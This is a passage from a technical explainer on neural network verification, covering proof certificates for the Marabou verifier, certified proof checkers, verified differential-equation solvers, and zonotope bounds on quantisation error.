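- The first neuron is inactive, so a₁ = 0. The network's equation y − a₁ + 2a₂ = 0 cannot hold, because its left side is at least 0.6.
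- Only the first neuron is active, so x ≤ 0.5. Adding a₁ − x = 0 to the network's equation gives y + 2a₂ − x = 0, but the left side is at least 0.1.
- Both neurons are active, so x ≥ 0.5. Adding a₁ − x = 0 and subtracting twice a₂ − x + 0.5 = 0 gives y + x − 1 = 0, but the left side is again at least 0.1.

The third leaf has to store only the multipliers 1, 1 and −2. *Farkas' lemma*, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Marabou can collect them during its calculation because the simplex method adds multiples of equations to one another.

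The checker first confirms that the root contains the right network and condition. It then walks through the tree, confirms that the two branches of each split cover both signs of the neuron's input, and recomputes the combination of equations at each leaf. This requires addition and multiplication but no division or search.

Verifiers also tighten the ranges of variables thousands of times during a search, and storing a proof for each change would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead store two lists of multipliers for each variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one for its upper bound, and update them whenever a bound changes. Some deductions from ReLU do not follow from linear equations alone. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. The certificate records such steps as *lemmas*, each of which must follow one of a few rules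 built into the checker. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) aims to make these certificates smaller, since the same result can have several proofs.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 questions about ACAS Xu, 113 of which Marabou answered with a proof. Writing certificates increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking one was usually much faster than finding the proof. Of 1.46 million leaves, 77 failed the check, and these belonged to 16 of the 113 proofs. The SMT solver cvc5, which is slower but less prone to arithmetic errors, then proved each of the 77 cases in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were correct despite the errors in some of its proofs.

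The 5.7% probably understates the full overhead, because Isac and colleagues had to switch off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce certificates. The certificates do not cover Marabou's preprocessing of the network, and they can become exponentially large because every leaf of the search tree needs an entry. A method that always produced short certificates would prove that the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, and whether they are is a major open question.

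In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose shortening certificates by verifying a smaller network. CORA can remove neurons with similar output ranges and replace their effect on the next layer with an interval. For example, if a neuron has an output between 0.09 and 0.11 and a weight of −5, its contribution is replaced by the interval from −0.55 to −0.45. The certificate then combines a proof that the smaller network is safe with a proof that its possible outputs include those of the original. Elboher and colleagues expect this to save memory and time but had not yet implemented or measured it. Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, who develop NeuralSAT, have also published a method for generating and checking proofs. The competition's organisers hope to require certificates eventually.

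### Who checks the checker?

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that checks it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, so it could make some of the same errors as the verifier. But the checker is far smaller than the verifier, so proving it correct is realistic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a new checker written and proved correct in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The computer-checked proof shows that if this checker accepts a contradiction, the original question has no counterexample. The argument that Marabou's multipliers can be converted into the form the new checker needs has been made only on paper, not checked by computer. An error in that argument could make the checker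 reject a good certificate, but not accept a bad one.

Fabian Immler took the more demanding approach of verifying a differential equation solver itself. His program encloses solutions using Runge–Kutta formulas and affine arithmetic. In the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, he formalised the theory of initial value problems and proved that the program's enclosures contain the true solutions despite rounding errors. He then used the solver to repeat the computer calculations in Tucker's proof about the Lorenz attractor. The verification did not cover the part of the argument near the origin, which Tucker had worked out by hand.

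A verified solver needs no certificate because its proof covers every result it can return, but every faster algorithm needs a new proof before anyone can use it. With certificates, developers can change the verifier freely because a bug in it leads to a rejected certificate instead of a false guarantee. Solvers for differential equations can divide the work similarly. In JuliaReach, for example, only the Picard check of the approximate solution needs careful rounding and a correctness proof.

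### Proofs about the wrong network

A certificate does not show that the network and the condition in the file are the intended ones. Until 2026, the competition's format for conditions, VNN-LIB, had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and comes with shared parsers, which makes it less likely that a tool proves an unintended condition. The network in the file may also be a simplified version of the one used in practice. One application behind the nn4sys benchmark uses several small networks to find entries in a database, and the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers had trouble with this structure, so the designers trained a single larger network for the benchmark, and a proof about that network does not apply to the original ones.

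Engineers often create a similar gap deliberately when they quantise a network, storing its numbers as integers with only a few bits to save memory and energy. With steps of 1/16, for example, a weight of 0.3 becomes 5/16, or 0.3125. With six bits and no sign, the largest value is 63/16, so the program *clamps* an activation of 5 to 3.9375. A proof about the original network does not cover the quantised one unless somebody bounds the difference between them.

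In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) compute such a bound with zonotopes. The quantised network replaces ReLU with a staircase that rounds to the nearest integer and clamps the result between 0 and a maximum C. Debbas and colleagues enclose the whole staircase in a single band, as the usual rule does for ReLU, whereas handling rounding and clamping separately would add two new symbols per neuron. If the neuron's input x stays between the two clamping limits, the band is x + 0.5ε. If all inputs round to the same integer, the output is constant and needs no new symbol. For wider ranges, they derive the slope and position of the narrowest band.

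Their method passes one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantised one, and subtracts the results. A slower version uses constrained zonotopes, whose inequalities exclude impossible values such as outputs below 0. The table gives the average width of the bounds on the quantisation error for both versions and for the symbolic method of QEBVerif, an earlier tool, on ten ACAS Xu networks with 6, 8 and 10 bits.

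| Permitted change in each input | Zonotopes | Constrained zonotopes | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.023 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 0.051 | 175 | 112 | 74 |
| 0.102 | 1,108 | 706 | 435 |

Plain zonotopes took about 2 milliseconds on average, constrained zonotopes 0.4 seconds and QEBVerif 0.6 seconds. Constrained zonotopes gave the tightest bounds for the two smallest input ranges, and QEBVerif gave the tightest for the others.

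For large input ranges, the zonotope bounds barely depend on how finely the network is quantised. When each input could change by 0.074, they varied by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although the steps are 16 times finer with 10 bits. The likely cause is the dependency problem. The two networks do nearly the same thing, but their zonotopes share no symbols, so little cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Debbas and colleagues also gave both networks the same input symbols, but this changed the average width by only 0.02%. Most of the excess width therefore seems to come from the relaxation errors, which still had separate symbols. Bounding the difference at every layer, as the method for global robustness does, might reduce this excess.

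### Adding the gap to the bounds

If the outputs of the verified and deployed networks are proven to differ by at most e, and the verified outputs lie in a set Y, then the deployed outputs lie in Y widened by e in every direction. In the two-neuron example, the bound proved with zonotopes was y ≤ 0.75 and the limit was 0.8, so the proof also covers any implementation whose output differs by at most 0.05. For a classifier, the correct class must lead by more than 2e in the verified network, because both of the scores being compared can shift by up to e.

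In a control loop or a differential equation, the error term must be added at every step, because each error affects everything that follows. If the true rate of change differs from the model f(x) by at most e in each component, the solver can enclose the solutions of x′ = f(x) + w, where w is an unknown disturbance that must be allowed to vary over time, with each component between −e and e. One quadrotor benchmark replaces the flight equations with a small ReLU network. If someone bounded the approximation error and the proof still succeeded with the disturbance included, the proof would also hold for the flight equations.

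The same idea repairs proofs about Euler steps. For x′ = x from x = 1, ten steps of length 0.1 gave 2.594, below the true value of 2.718. By Taylor's theorem, each step leaves out 0.005·x(τ) for some time τ during the step. If x is the value at the start of the step, the Picard check shows that x(τ) lies between x and x/0.9. The next value is therefore between 1.105x and 1.1056x, and ten steps give an enclosure of [2.714, 2.729], which contains the true value.

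The bound e follows from known formulas for Euler steps, rounding and quantisation, but it has to come from measurements for wind, friction or a worn sensor. If those measurements miss the worst case, the guarantee can fail even when the software rounds correctly, passes every test and writes a valid certificate.
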